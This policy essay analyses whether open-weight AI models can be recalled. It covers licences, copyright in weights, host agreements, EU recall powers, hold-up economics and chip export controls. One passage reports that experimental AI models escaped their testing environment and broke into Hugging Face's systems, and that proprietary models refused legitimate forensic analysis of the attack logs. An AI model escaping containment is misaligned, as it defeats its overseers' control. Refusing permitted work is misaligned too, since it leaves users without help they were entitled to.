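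The MIT licence, which the Chinese company DeepSeek chose for its R1 model, contains no such promise. It grants permission without specifying how long it lasts or whether the licensor can end it. American lawyers disagree about whether a licensor can revoke a licence that nobody paid for. A user who had built a business on the model could argue that revocation would be unfair because they had relied on the licence. The argument would probably succeed, but the user would need a judge to accept it. Moonshot adapted the MIT wording for Kimi K3 and left the same gap.

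Meta kept more control over Llama. It may terminate the licence of any user who breaches its terms, and the user must then delete the model. The Llama 4 terms also deny companies based in the EU any right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Such a company can still easily obtain and run a copy without permission.

The older Gemma models come with similar terms. Under the *Gemma Terms of Use*, Google may end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete every copy, including modified versions and models the user trained to imitate Gemma. Google lists the prohibited uses on a separate web page, and the terms don't settle whether later changes to that list bind existing users. Google switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026), and so gave up its contractual right to demand deletion for that model.

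Some developers include a ground for termination unrelated to misuse. The licence of MiniMax, a Chinese developer, ends for anyone who sues over the model claiming infringement of their own intellectual property. A newspaper that used the model and later found its articles in the training data would lose its licence if it sued for infringement.

In the older Gemma terms, Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that a user is breaking the rules. The same phrase appears in several OpenRAIL licences, which let people share a model freely but forbid a list of harmful uses. One is the BigCode OpenRAIL-M licence, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a collection of licence texts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released under a related licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which the drafters' *FAQ* describes as an updated version of BigScience OpenRAIL-M.

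This clause gives a developer a right that it has no means of exercising. It could block a user of its own service, or a user whose software takes instructions from its servers, but it has no access to a file on somebody else's disk. The drafters conceded in their notes on the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* that, for some kinds of misuse, licence restrictions "might not be enough" once a model is openly available.

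### What a licence is worth in court

All these terms depend on the developer owning something that others need permission to copy, and it is unsettled whether weights qualify. American copyright protects original works by human authors, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., confirmed that a machine cannot be the author. A training algorithm, not a human, sets the numbers in a weights file through repeated small corrections. The money and effort spent on producing them don't establish copyright either, because in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone is not enough.

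A developer could argue that its engineers shape the weights by choosing the model's design, training data and training goals, much as a photographer's choices shape a photograph. The comparison has some merit, but a photographer can usually predict how the picture will look, while an engineer cannot predict the individual weights. No American court appears to have decided whether copyright protects weights.

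Other kinds of protection look weaker still. The EU has a special right for databases that cost a lot to compile, but only makers from the EU can claim it, which excludes American and Chinese developers. European developers would struggle to claim it too, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that the cost of creating data, as opposed to collecting it, doesn't count. Trade-secret law doesn't protect weights once they are public. When Meta sent takedown requests over leaked copies of its first Llama model in 2023, Hugging Face and GitHub complied, so no court had to rule on Meta's rights.

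If copyright doesn't cover weights, a licence can work only as a contract, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Google tries to avoid this limit by applying the Gemma terms to the models "regardless of the source" and by treating any use as acceptance. It might be able to enforce the terms against a company that downloaded Gemma from an official page and saw them there, but enforcing them against someone who got an unlabelled file from a friend would be much harder. Such a licence therefore becomes harder to enforce as copies spread, which is when a developer would most want to enforce it.

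A licensor can enforce even a valid licence only against users it can find and hold to account. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, observes that a credible legal threat "can work surprisingly well", at least against such users. An anonymous user has little reason to fear one, and neither does a foreign government, which can usually claim immunity in other countries' courts and may be able to influence its own. Even in the United States, a copyright owner who sues the federal government for infringement can win money but not an order to stop.

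Military researchers have ignored such terms at least once. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutions under the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta's rules forbid military use, but the company could do little beyond calling this use unauthorised.

Termination clauses constrain law-abiding recipients most. If Google told a Danish hospital that it had breached the Gemma terms, the hospital's lawyers might well advise it to delete the model, even if they thought Google was wrong, because a court case would cost more than a replacement. A criminal would ignore the same notice. A right of termination can therefore give a supplier some leverage over a friendly government or a bank, but it does almost nothing to prevent serious misuse. A recipient that wants protection from its supplier should prefer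 a model under Apache 2.0 to a slightly better one whose licence ends on breach.

### Hosts and the Kimi K3 licence

Stopping companies from hosting a model is much easier than deleting the copies. Hosts advertise, have offices and sign contracts, and most would rather drop one model than fight a lawsuit over it.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is aimed at hosts, meaning companies that sell access to a language model in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, for example through an API. If a host and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, the host must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. The threshold applies to the group's total revenue, not just its revenue from Kimi. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells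 models exceeds it.

Purely internal use is exempt from this requirement, so a ministry whose staff use Kimi K3 on the ministry's own machines needs no agreement. A company that builds the model into a feature of a larger product isn't a host under the licence either. Moonshot's earlier K2 licence required only that the largest commercial users display the model's name.

The new clause didn't stop other companies from hosting the model. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts sharing revenue with Moonshot would be expected to charge the same price, but these hosts could also just be matching it. Interconnected reports that American companies were signing agreements.

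Moonshot now has a way to stop a large host, which it lacked with K2, because it can refuse to sign an agreement or let one lapse. A host could argue that nobody owns weights and keep hosting the model anyway, but a big cloud company has little to gain from testing that argument in court.

The agreements also make it easier for governments to restrict hosts. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has questioned whether American courts would let the government ban a company from merely downloading and running a published model, since the download might count as a protected transfer of information. Interconnected argues that a contract with Moonshot is clearly a business transaction, which the US government could block under its rules on foreign technology suppliers or by putting Moonshot on a sanctions list.

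Customers of a host can also face restrictions that don't appear in the public licence. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, bars customers from using the models' output to build competing AI systems. It may suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a violation.

Pressure on hosts is more effective against larger models. NTIA points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests have more effect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so its users hardly need a host. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of about twenty Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $500,000. If every host dropped Kimi K3, most small companies and petty criminals would lose access to it. A government, a large company or a well-funded criminal group could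 still buy the machines, or rent them from a cloud company that doesn't check what its customers run.

### Orders to recall a model

Governments can order a recall even if the developer doesn't want one. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and if the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, it can accept binding promises to reduce that risk instead. The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it applies them.

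The Act defines a recall by its purpose, as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of an AI system to its provider, or to take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal is a measure that aims to keep a system from reaching the market. Both definitions concern AI systems, meaning finished applications, and the Act doesn't define either term separately for models. It therefore isn't clear what a provider would have to do about weights it has already published. A sensible reading is that it would have to do whatever it still can, since a fine wouldn't enable it to find and delete every copy.

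If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall a published model, Moonshot could close its own service to Europeans, delete its pages on Hugging Face, refuse to renew its agreements with hosts and ask known users to stop using the model. It could also decide the European market wasn't worth the trouble and do nothing, and the Commission would then have to collect a fine from a company in Beijing.

The order would not bind the people who had re-uploaded the weights, because Article 93 applies only to the model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems that present a risk, and can act against companies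 that sell them or use them at work. They could order a hospital in Lyon to stop using a diagnostic tool that contained the model, but only if they knew the hospital had it.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before starting training. The first version defined this as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives. Developers of open models feared that the duty would extend to copies on other people's computers. Since nobody can guarantee such a shutdown, that would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights.

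Wiener and the legislature then narrowed the definition to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. That made the duty possible to fulfil, but a developer could now satisfy it after a public release by switching off its own servers while thousands of other copies kept running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for other reasons, mainly that it singled out large models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

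A lesser-known part of the bill came closer to controlling copies that other people held. It would have required companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run a model. The requirement covered only customers who rented enough to train one of the most expensive models, so it would have missed anyone running a published model on a few dozen chips. Lawmakers could have set the threshold lower. A rule like this controls the machines, which are scarce and belong to known companies, so it doesn't depend on finding every file.

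*Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues for this approach more generally. He accepts that release is "effectively irreversible" for the developer, but points out that others still make decisions afterwards. Websites such as Hugging Face decide what to distribute, and companies that build products decide what data and tools a model can use. He would place legal duties on each of them for those decisions. This is a reasonable way to handle ordinary harms such as fraud and faulty products, but it offers much less against someone who keeps a private copy and makes all of these decisions alone. He would also allow a government to block a release if the model would make a catastrophe much easier and the block would substantially reduce the danger.

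### How far each claim holds

Nobody can delete every copy of a model that more than a few people have wanted, because one unknown or unwilling holder is enough to prevent it. Even if the provider gave the weights to a single known recipient, and that recipient agrees to delete its copy, the provider can't verify that no backup exists.

The licence determines whether a licensor can revoke legal permission to use the weights. The licensor can't do so under Apache 2.0, but can after a breach under the Llama terms and the older Gemma terms. It is uncertain whether the licensor can do so under MIT or the Kimi K3 licence. If courts decide that copyright doesn't cover weights, many holders won't need permission.

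The claim that nobody can stop hosts from offering a model is the weakest. A developer with the right licence, or a government with authority over the main cloud companies, can make a large model hard to rent where it can enforce that licence or its laws. Either would have more trouble with hosts in countries that don't cooperate, and its power shrinks as cheaper chips let more people run the model themselves.

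A state that wants to be safe from its supplier therefore needs its own copy, the machines to run it and a licence that the supplier can't end. If it relies on a foreign host instead, it can still lose access overnight. A government trying to contain a dangerous model can put pressure on hosts, which can make misuse harder and delay it for a while but can't disable the remaining copies.

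## How an irrevocable grant makes a promise credible and removes a way to enforce conditions

Being unable to take back a model can give a developer an advantage in bargaining, because a promise is easier to believe when the person making it cannot break it. Most developers would also count it as a loss of control.

The argument for an irrevocable grant rests on the claim that a provider that can cut off a recipient can't reliably promise never to do so. The recipient foresees this and builds less around the model than it would if it were sure of the supply, which leaves both sides worse off. Handing over the weights removes the provider's power to cut off the recipient, so the recipient can believe the promise and build. But the provider may have wanted that power for a good purpose, such as getting the recipient to give up a dangerous project.

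### Why a promise alone may not be enough

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, studied negotiators who gain an advantage by limiting their own choices. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

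Schelling also noted that the seller can get around this device by offering the third person a small sum to cancel the bet and threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third person would collect nothing. The negotiation then moves to the seller and the third person. The bet binds the buyer firmly only if the third person is hard to reach, or if the buyer has made bets with so many people that buying them all off would cost too much.

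A provider's promise of uninterrupted service has a similar weakness. The provider could agree to pay a heavy penalty for stopping, but supply contracts commonly excuse a company that stops on its government's orders. In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed the order to cut off foreigners, though it called the order a misunderstanding and apologised to its customers. It did not object to the government having such a power, and said that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune reported. A foreign ministry could conclude that its supply had resumed because Washington was satisfied.

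The ministry's copy of the weights keeps running on its own machines no matter who changes their mind. The ministry can check this by disconnecting the machines from the internet and seeing whether the model still works. Schelling stresses that a commitment has to be visible to the other side, and few promises between governments are this easy to verify.

Schelling's buyer limits his own options to get better terms from the seller. A provider that hands over weights gives up the chance to demand more from the recipient later, in the hope that the recipient will rely on the model now.

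### The hold-up problem

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains the recipient's worry with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long contract on quantity, quality and price. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine can legally supply cheap, high-ash coal and demand a high price for anything better, because bringing coal from elsewhere may be very expensive. Economists call this hold-up. The plant's owner expects this kind of trouble and may therefore build at an equal distance from several mines instead, even though transport will cost more.

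Contracts for AI models leave similar gaps. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for the open-weight developer Reflection, leading proprietary models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safeguards wrongly flagged the forensic work as hacking. Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. No supplier was trying to extract a concession, but the episode shows that the supplier of a hosted model decides how it can be used when something happens that the customer hadn't planned for.

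The economist Oliver Williamson concentrated on the waste in bargaining between firms that already depend on each other. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart turned to the investments that firms never make because they expect that bargaining, and Hart developed the theory further with John Moore. In their account, the owner of an asset is whoever may decide what the contract leaves open. If a power plant buys a coal mine, it can order low-ash coal, so it can safely build next to the mine. A ministry that holds a model's weights has the same kind of control over its copy.

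Suppose a health ministry can spend €30 million to build services on a foreign model, and that the services are worth €50 million with the model and nothing without it. Once the ministry has spent the money, the provider can threaten to withdraw the model unless it gets a share of that value. If the provider can claim half, the ministry receives €25 million after spending €30 million. The ministry foresees this loss and doesn't build, so neither side gets anything. If the ministry holds the weights, nobody can demand a share later, and it nets €20 million.

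The provider can also gain by selling the weights for 10 before the ministry starts, which would leave each side with 10. Without the sale, the ministry would not build the services, so the provider's power to take half of them would be worth nothing.

Fear of hold-up mostly stops projects that were barely worthwhile anyway. If p is the probability that the provider will make its demand, the ministry's expected gain is 50 − 25p − 30, or 20 − 25p. This is positive as long as p is below 80 percent, so the ministry would have to be very suspicious to abandon the project. If the services cost 45 to build instead of 30, the expected gain is only 5 − 25p, and a probability above 20 percent is enough to stop the ministry.

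Another remedy leaves the provider's power intact. Hart points out that if a contract can specify the investment, the supplier can pay the buyer in advance for the risk. In the example, the provider could contribute 10 towards the building costs, leaving the ministry with 5 and the provider with 15. This works less well when the investment is hard to specify in a contract, like the years staff spend learning to use a model, or when the ministry fears a political demand that money can't make up for.

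In this theory, buying a mine gives its manager less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner can take some of the gains. Unlike a mine, weights can be copied, so the provider keeps its own copy when it hands them over. It still gives up future income from the recipient, and after a public release it has to compete with other companies that host the model. This leaves it with less money and less reason to train a better model. Buying the mine also doesn't help much if the manager is irreplaceable, since the manager can still demand a huge raise. A recipient that can't run the model without the provider's engineers is in much the same position as the mine's buyer.

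### Licensing a rival to reassure buyers

Companies faced this problem long before AI, and some solved it by inviting competition. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Farrell and Gallini (1988) modelled a monopolist whose customers must pay set-up costs before they can use its product. The monopolist can't guarantee low prices after customers have paid those costs, and customers who anticipate this buy less. The monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to let a competitor in later if the set-up costs are large, but it can typically earn just as much without that commitment if they are small.

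Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to quality, which is harder than price to fix in a contract. A single supplier can promise good quality and then deliver less. If it licenses a rival, the two have to compete on quality, so buyers believe the promise and demand grows. Licensing can therefore be profitable even when it raises production costs.

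In the best-known case, IBM wanted a second supplier for the Intel processors in its personal computers, and in 1982 Intel signed a ten-year agreement to exchange technology with its rival AMD. But Intel did not share the design of its next major processor, the 386, when it launched the chip in 1985. AMD went to arbitration and won an award in 1992, when the 386 was already old. The second source protected buyers of the older processors, which AMD already knew how to make, much better than it protected buyers of the 386.

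An open-weight release gives customers a second source without this weakness, at least for the released model, because the developer has already handed over everything a rival host needs to run it. A restrictive licence like Kimi K3's weakens this guarantee for customers who rely on large hosts.

The alternative can help even if the customer never uses it. *Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* (2023) describes a gas supplier that has every incentive to promise low prices until its customer has built the pipeline, and then to charge as much as it profitably can. The customer could also invest in facilities for liquefied gas. If the supplier matched the price of liquefied gas, the customer would never use these facilities, but having them would limit how far the supplier could raise its price. A ministry can likewise use a hosted model every day and keep a tested open-weight model in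 reserve, which reduces the provider's leverage.

### The condition that becomes unenforceable

A provider may also want to make continued supply depend on the recipient's conduct, which is called conditionality. Suppose it offers a state access to a model if the state gives up a dangerous project. The state values the access at 40 and the project at 25. The project might be a weapons programme, or an attempt to build a powerful AI system without adequate precautions.

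| What the state has | Value if it gives up the project | Value if it pursues the project |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, which the provider ends after a breach | 40 | 25 |
| Its own copy of the weights | 40 | 65 |

With hosted access, the state complies because keeping access is worth 40 and breaking its promise is worth only 25. With the weights, it keeps the 40 either way and gains another 25 by breaking its promise. It might still comply out of principle or fear of some other punishment, but it no longer has to comply to keep the model.

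Hosted access enforces the condition only if the provider is likely to discover a breach. If the chance of discovery is d, a state that cheats can expect 25 + 40 × (1 − d). A state does better by cheating whenever d is below 62.5 percent. The chance of discovering a secret laboratory might well be lower than that, in which case the provider gives up little enforcement by handing over the weights.

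A provider can still attach conditions to an irrevocable grant if the recipient can meet them beforehand. If a state has to dismantle a facility that would take ten years to rebuild, the provider can wait until inspectors confirm the demolition and then deliver the weights. This shifts the risk to the state, which might dismantle the facility and receive nothing. Waiting also doesn't work for a promise of continuing restraint, which a state can break the day after delivery.

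A provider that has the power to enforce a safety condition can use it to enforce other demands. The state in the example gives up 25 to keep 40, so it would still comply if further demands, such as a vote at the United Nations or a change to its tax law, took away almost another 15. The state will expect such demands, which brings back the hold-up problem.

Suppose the state is afraid to build on the hosted model and uses it only for work it could easily do some other way, so that access is worth 15 instead of the full 40. Since 15 is less than the 25 it would gain from the dangerous project, it pursues the project even though the provider can cut it off. A provider that wants to use supply to prevent dangerous projects therefore has good reason to reassure recipients that it won't cut them off over anything else. An open-ended power to withdraw access gives them little reassurance, and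 once they have a copy of the weights, the provider can no longer enforce the safety condition or its other demands by cutting off access.

### Proposals to share AI in return for restraint

Several proposals for international agreements offer states a share of AI's benefits if they accept limits on their conduct. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, raise the possibility of a bargain like Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to safe development and keep high-risk models away from non-members. In return, they could receive computing power, access to AI systems or a share of the money the technology earns.

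Such a bargain could also persuade a state to stop taking risks to catch up with the leaders, if it expected to gain more from its share than from racing. Dennis and colleagues say this works only if the leaders' promise is credible, and they give reasons to doubt it. The UN has long asked wealthy countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target. If a leading state broke its promise, a recipient that had planned around shared benefits could end up more vulnerable than before.

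Dennis and colleagues consider sharing access to AI systems through apps, APIs and open-weight models. They suggest that developers of the most advanced systems could at least start with controlled API access, since nobody can recall a capability once it has spread widely. They also warn that a leading state could exploit a recipient's dependence on this access by threatening to revoke it unless the recipient adopted certain policies. Open weights would remove that threat, but the leading state could not then withdraw access from a recipient that went back to racing. Sharing the weights might even encourage the recipient to race, because in some models of AI competition, sharing technology with a lagging state improves its chances of winning and so gives it a reason to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided.

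Other proposals would give an international body control of the technology. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project under an international treaty that would share the benefits of its research among member states while controlling sensitive research. This arrangement fits hosted access much better than distributing weights. A say in the project's decisions would give members some protection, but a member that lost a vote would have no copy of the weights to fall back on.

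*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or acquire AI systems and distribute them, especially to countries that the market serves badly. The Collaborative might also serve as a legitimate international channel for access to powerful AI. Distributing systems could mean providing a service or transferring weights bilaterally. To decide who had legitimate access to a powerful model, the Collaborative would need to keep the weights or trust every recipient to guard them.

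*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals that combine rewards for joining with penalties for staying out. In one of them, a state can be certified only if it restricts trade in AI products with uncertified states. This penalty works for hosted services and chips, which a seller can refuse to supply, but it has little effect on a state that has already downloaded a good model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies on control of computing power in its four scenarios for AI governance, one of which is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A scheme that controls computing power could retain some means of enforcement even if the models were public.

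Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, want to combine technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. These aims hardly conflict for a crop-disease model, but they do for a general-purpose model that can also help an attacker break into a power grid. Handing over the weights of such a model is the most complete form of transfer and also the hardest to reconcile with non-proliferation.

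The June directive made proposals based on hosted access less persuasive. Five days later, Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on countries' efforts to gain more control over the AI they use and the implications for American policy. Their memo, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, considers whether the United States could offer assured access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. It reports that the United States often isn't seen as a credible long-term partner. The bargain looked most workable with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, because they could retaliate if Washington broke its word. But a country may be able to use such leverage only once before providers find another source, and poorer countries may have none. The memo adds that many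 parts of the world are more concerned about dependence and economic development than about catastrophic risks. A provider would therefore have to offer more to get commitments about those risks.

### Whether a weaker commitment would do

If treaties, competition or reputation can reassure recipients well enough, providers don't need to give up the ability to withdraw a model to get recipients to build on it. A treaty binds the government as well as the company, which would have mattered in June. But governments can withdraw from treaties or reinterpret them, and Dennis and colleagues note that international commitments often lack strong enforcement.

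Under Atoms for Peace, the United States agreed in 1963 to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and four years later Congress made such exports conditional on international inspection of all the recipient's nuclear facilities. India refused, and in 1982 France took over the supply with American consent. India had good reason to feel that the United States had changed the terms halfway through. The United States didn't get the inspections it had asked for, because withholding fuel is a weak threat when another supplier is available.

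Having several providers helps in the same way. If the health ministry could move its services to another provider at a cost of 15, the first provider could never extract more than 15 from it. The ministry would still net at least 5, so building would be worthwhile even without the weights. But the second provider has to be independent of whatever might stop the first. The World Economic Forum article cites an estimate that three providers account for about 88 percent of American companies' API use. All three are American, so a foreign customer could switch among them to escape a price rise, but not to escape an order from the US government.

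Reputation may restrain a company more than a treaty does. Schelling calls pledging one's reputation a potent commitment, and sometimes the only one available, if other people can see both the promise and the outcome. If a provider with thousands of customers openly pressured one of them, it would frighten many of the others. But reputation would not stop a provider from secretly reducing the quality of its service, and companies can also break promises when enough money is at stake. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, with any excess going to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues note that by early 2025 it reportedly planned to abandon this arrangement to attract investors.

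Many customers evidently find the existing assurances good enough. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of millions of people had been given access to the model it was switching off, and the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services is providing Claude to 50,000 of its employees. Farrell and Gallini's model predicts this for customers with small set-up costs, such as someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters and can switch in an afternoon. The case for an irrevocable grant is much stronger for an army or a tax authority that has spent years building its systems around one model, and stronger still if that customer mainly fears the provider's government.

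Cutting off access may also harm the provider too much for the threat to be believable. In that case recipients risk little by relying on hosted access, but the provider can't use the threat to enforce conditions either, so handing over the weights changes less than both sides of the argument suppose.

A provider's threat to cut off a state may be believable for some purposes and not for others. Suppose cutting off the state would cost the provider 10 in lost business. The provider would accept that loss to stop a project likely to do the provider 60 in damage, but not to win a trade concession worth 5. If the state knows this, hosted access discourages the dangerous project and leaves the state fairly safe from coercion over minor demands, which is better than either giving the state a copy of the weights or giving the provider unlimited power to cut it off. But if the state buys so little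 that cutting it off costs the provider only 1, the threat over trade becomes believable too. Large customers can therefore rely on this protection much more than small ones.

### Gifts, freedom and gratitude

A provider that gives away weights may still hope for something in return. The sociologist Marcel Mauss argued a century ago that gifts in many societies carry an obligation to reciprocate, and governments seem to be aware of this. Dennis and colleagues describe how leading states can share AI to gain diplomatic support, openly or tacitly. They cite China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which makes shared benefits one of its three principles, and an American partnership that pledged $100 million for AI access and training in developing countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, likewise argue that the rivalry between the two countries strongly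 influences how AI's benefits spread.

Gratitude differs from leverage because the recipient can refuse a later request and keep the gift. A state that received weights from China might support a Chinese proposal out of gratitude or in the hope of more help, but China couldn't take the weights back if the state voted against the proposal. If the state depended on a Chinese hosted service, it would have to consider what it might lose by refusing, however friendly the original offer had been. Making the gift irrevocable may even increase goodwill, since the recipient has less reason to suspect that the supplier will later use it to apply pressure.

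Goodwill could in principle replace the lost condition. In the earlier example, the state gains 25 by pursuing its dangerous project after receiving the weights, so gratitude or a wish to stay on good terms with the giver would have to be worth more than 25 to it. That is a lot to expect of a government that believes the project matters to its security. Goodwill is more likely to be enough for small favours, and for bilateral transfers in which both sides know who gave what to whom. Someone who downloads a published model has made no promise to the developer, who may not even know that they have it.

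## What power a supplier keeps after handing over the weights

A supplier that has given away a model keeps some leverage if it still controls something else the recipient needs. Sharma (2026), a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese suppliers are building this kind of control. Sharma accepts that anyone who downloads a weights file can keep it forever, and that vendors "surrender their leashes once the weights ship", but argues that adopting countries come to depend on the next release and on the chips, cloud services, software and trained engineers they need to use the file.

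The argument draws on the history of telecom equipment. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia a national network with $1.5 billion of Chinese state credit, and didn't ask it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded the contracts without competition, and it lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to win some back. Removing equipment is also slow. The US Congress set aside $1.9 billion to take Chinese equipment out of rural networks. Approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

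Sharma concedes that the comparison fails for the weights file itself, which takes seconds to delete. The comparison does apply to what a country builds around the file. Ethiopia's experience also suggests that adding a second supplier can help, since doing so restored some of the country's bargaining power even though both suppliers were Chinese.

### The next model

In the earlier example, a cut-off cost the tax authority €50 million in the first year (100 − 60 + 10). Suppose the authority now has the weights and runs them on its own machines, and the supplier brings out a new model worth €130 million. If the supplier withholds the new model, the authority keeps using the old one and loses €30 million (130 − 100). Under hosted access, the supplier could have withheld both models, and the authority would have lost €80 million (130 − 60 + 10).

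The loss grows if the supplier keeps improving its models and nobody else does. A third model worth 170 would raise the loss to 70. The old model may also become less useful than it was. If tax cheats start using newer models to forge invoices, the authority's old model will catch fewer forgeries and may be worth only 80. An agency that defends computer networks would have this problem sooner, because its opponents can adopt each new model as it appears.

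Competition reduces the supplier's leverage. Suppose another company publishes a model worth 125. After paying 10 to switch, the authority gets 115 in the first year, so losing access to the supplier's new model leaves it 15 worse off that year and 5 worse off in each later year. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. On 3 August, Alibaba presented a competing model, Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion weights, and promised to publish them the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*).

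A recipient that fell out with Moonshot alone would therefore have had little to fear. But both companies are Chinese, and Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on its developers' most advanced weights. It could stop both from supplying weights abroad. If it did, the recipient would need an American or European open-weight model, which would probably be weaker, or a hosted service, with the risks that brings.

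The next model gives a supplier more leverage over the recipient of a bilateral transfer than over someone who downloads a public model. A supplier that transfers weights bilaterally can leave one recipient out of the next release. A company that publishes its weights can't easily withhold the next model from one country, because people elsewhere can download the file and pass it on. It would have to stop publishing, and lose the publicity and customers that open releases bring.

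### The machines a large model needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token. Most of the weights sit in groups called experts, and for each token the model uses 16 of 896 experts, plus two that it always uses. Different tokens use different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory. Moonshot trained the model to work with most of its weights stored at four bits (half a byte) each, so they fit in a 1.56-terabyte file.

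AMD (2026) ran the model on one machine with eight of its MI355X chips, each with 288 gibibytes of memory. The weights took up about 191 gibibytes on each chip, and the longest permitted input, a million tokens, added 14. A deployment guide for Moonshot AI's model lists a minimum of eight of these chips or eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and recommends several machines for a service with real traffic. The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more.

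Renting an eight-chip machine costs about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, according to *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026), published by the cloud company DigitalOcean. The customer pays this whether or not anybody uses the model. A person using 50 million tokens a month would pay at most $750 through an API, so renting the machine starts to be cheaper at around 40 such users. At the same hourly rate, 64 chips would cost about $222,000 a month, which a national tax authority could afford but most small companies couldn't.

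Fine-tuning Kimi K3 takes more memory than running it. Dugan notes that the four-bit format works only for running the model, and that at 16 bits the weights alone would need 5.6 terabytes of memory. A recipient may therefore be able to run the model on its own machines but still have to rent others to fine-tune it.

Older chips can run the model, but at a much higher price. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* compares two generations of Nvidia chips serving each user about 100 tokens a second. A million tokens cost $0.16 on the newer B300 and $4.85 on the H200, about thirty times as much. A country that can't buy new chips can keep using the models it has, but the next one may be too expensive to run even if its developer publishes the weights.

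### Who controls the chips

Nvidia and AMD are American companies, so the US government decides who can buy their chips. Since 19 November 2026, a new Commerce Department rule has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted from these countries. The rule's stated purpose is to keep chips away from China, and nothing suggests that the US government wanted concessions from the five countries' governments. But the US government can now refuse or delay a licence for any reason.

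The rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company needs one to do the same. That pushes Malaysian users towards renting from American companies, which leaves them more exposed than owning the chips would.

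A recipient that owns its machines can keep running them after an export ban. They will eventually fail, and spare parts may be hard to get, but the recipient has some years to find another source. A recipient that rents machines can lose access to them in an afternoon. Moving to another cloud company may take days or weeks if one has spare capacity, but that doesn't help if all the available companies answer to the same government.

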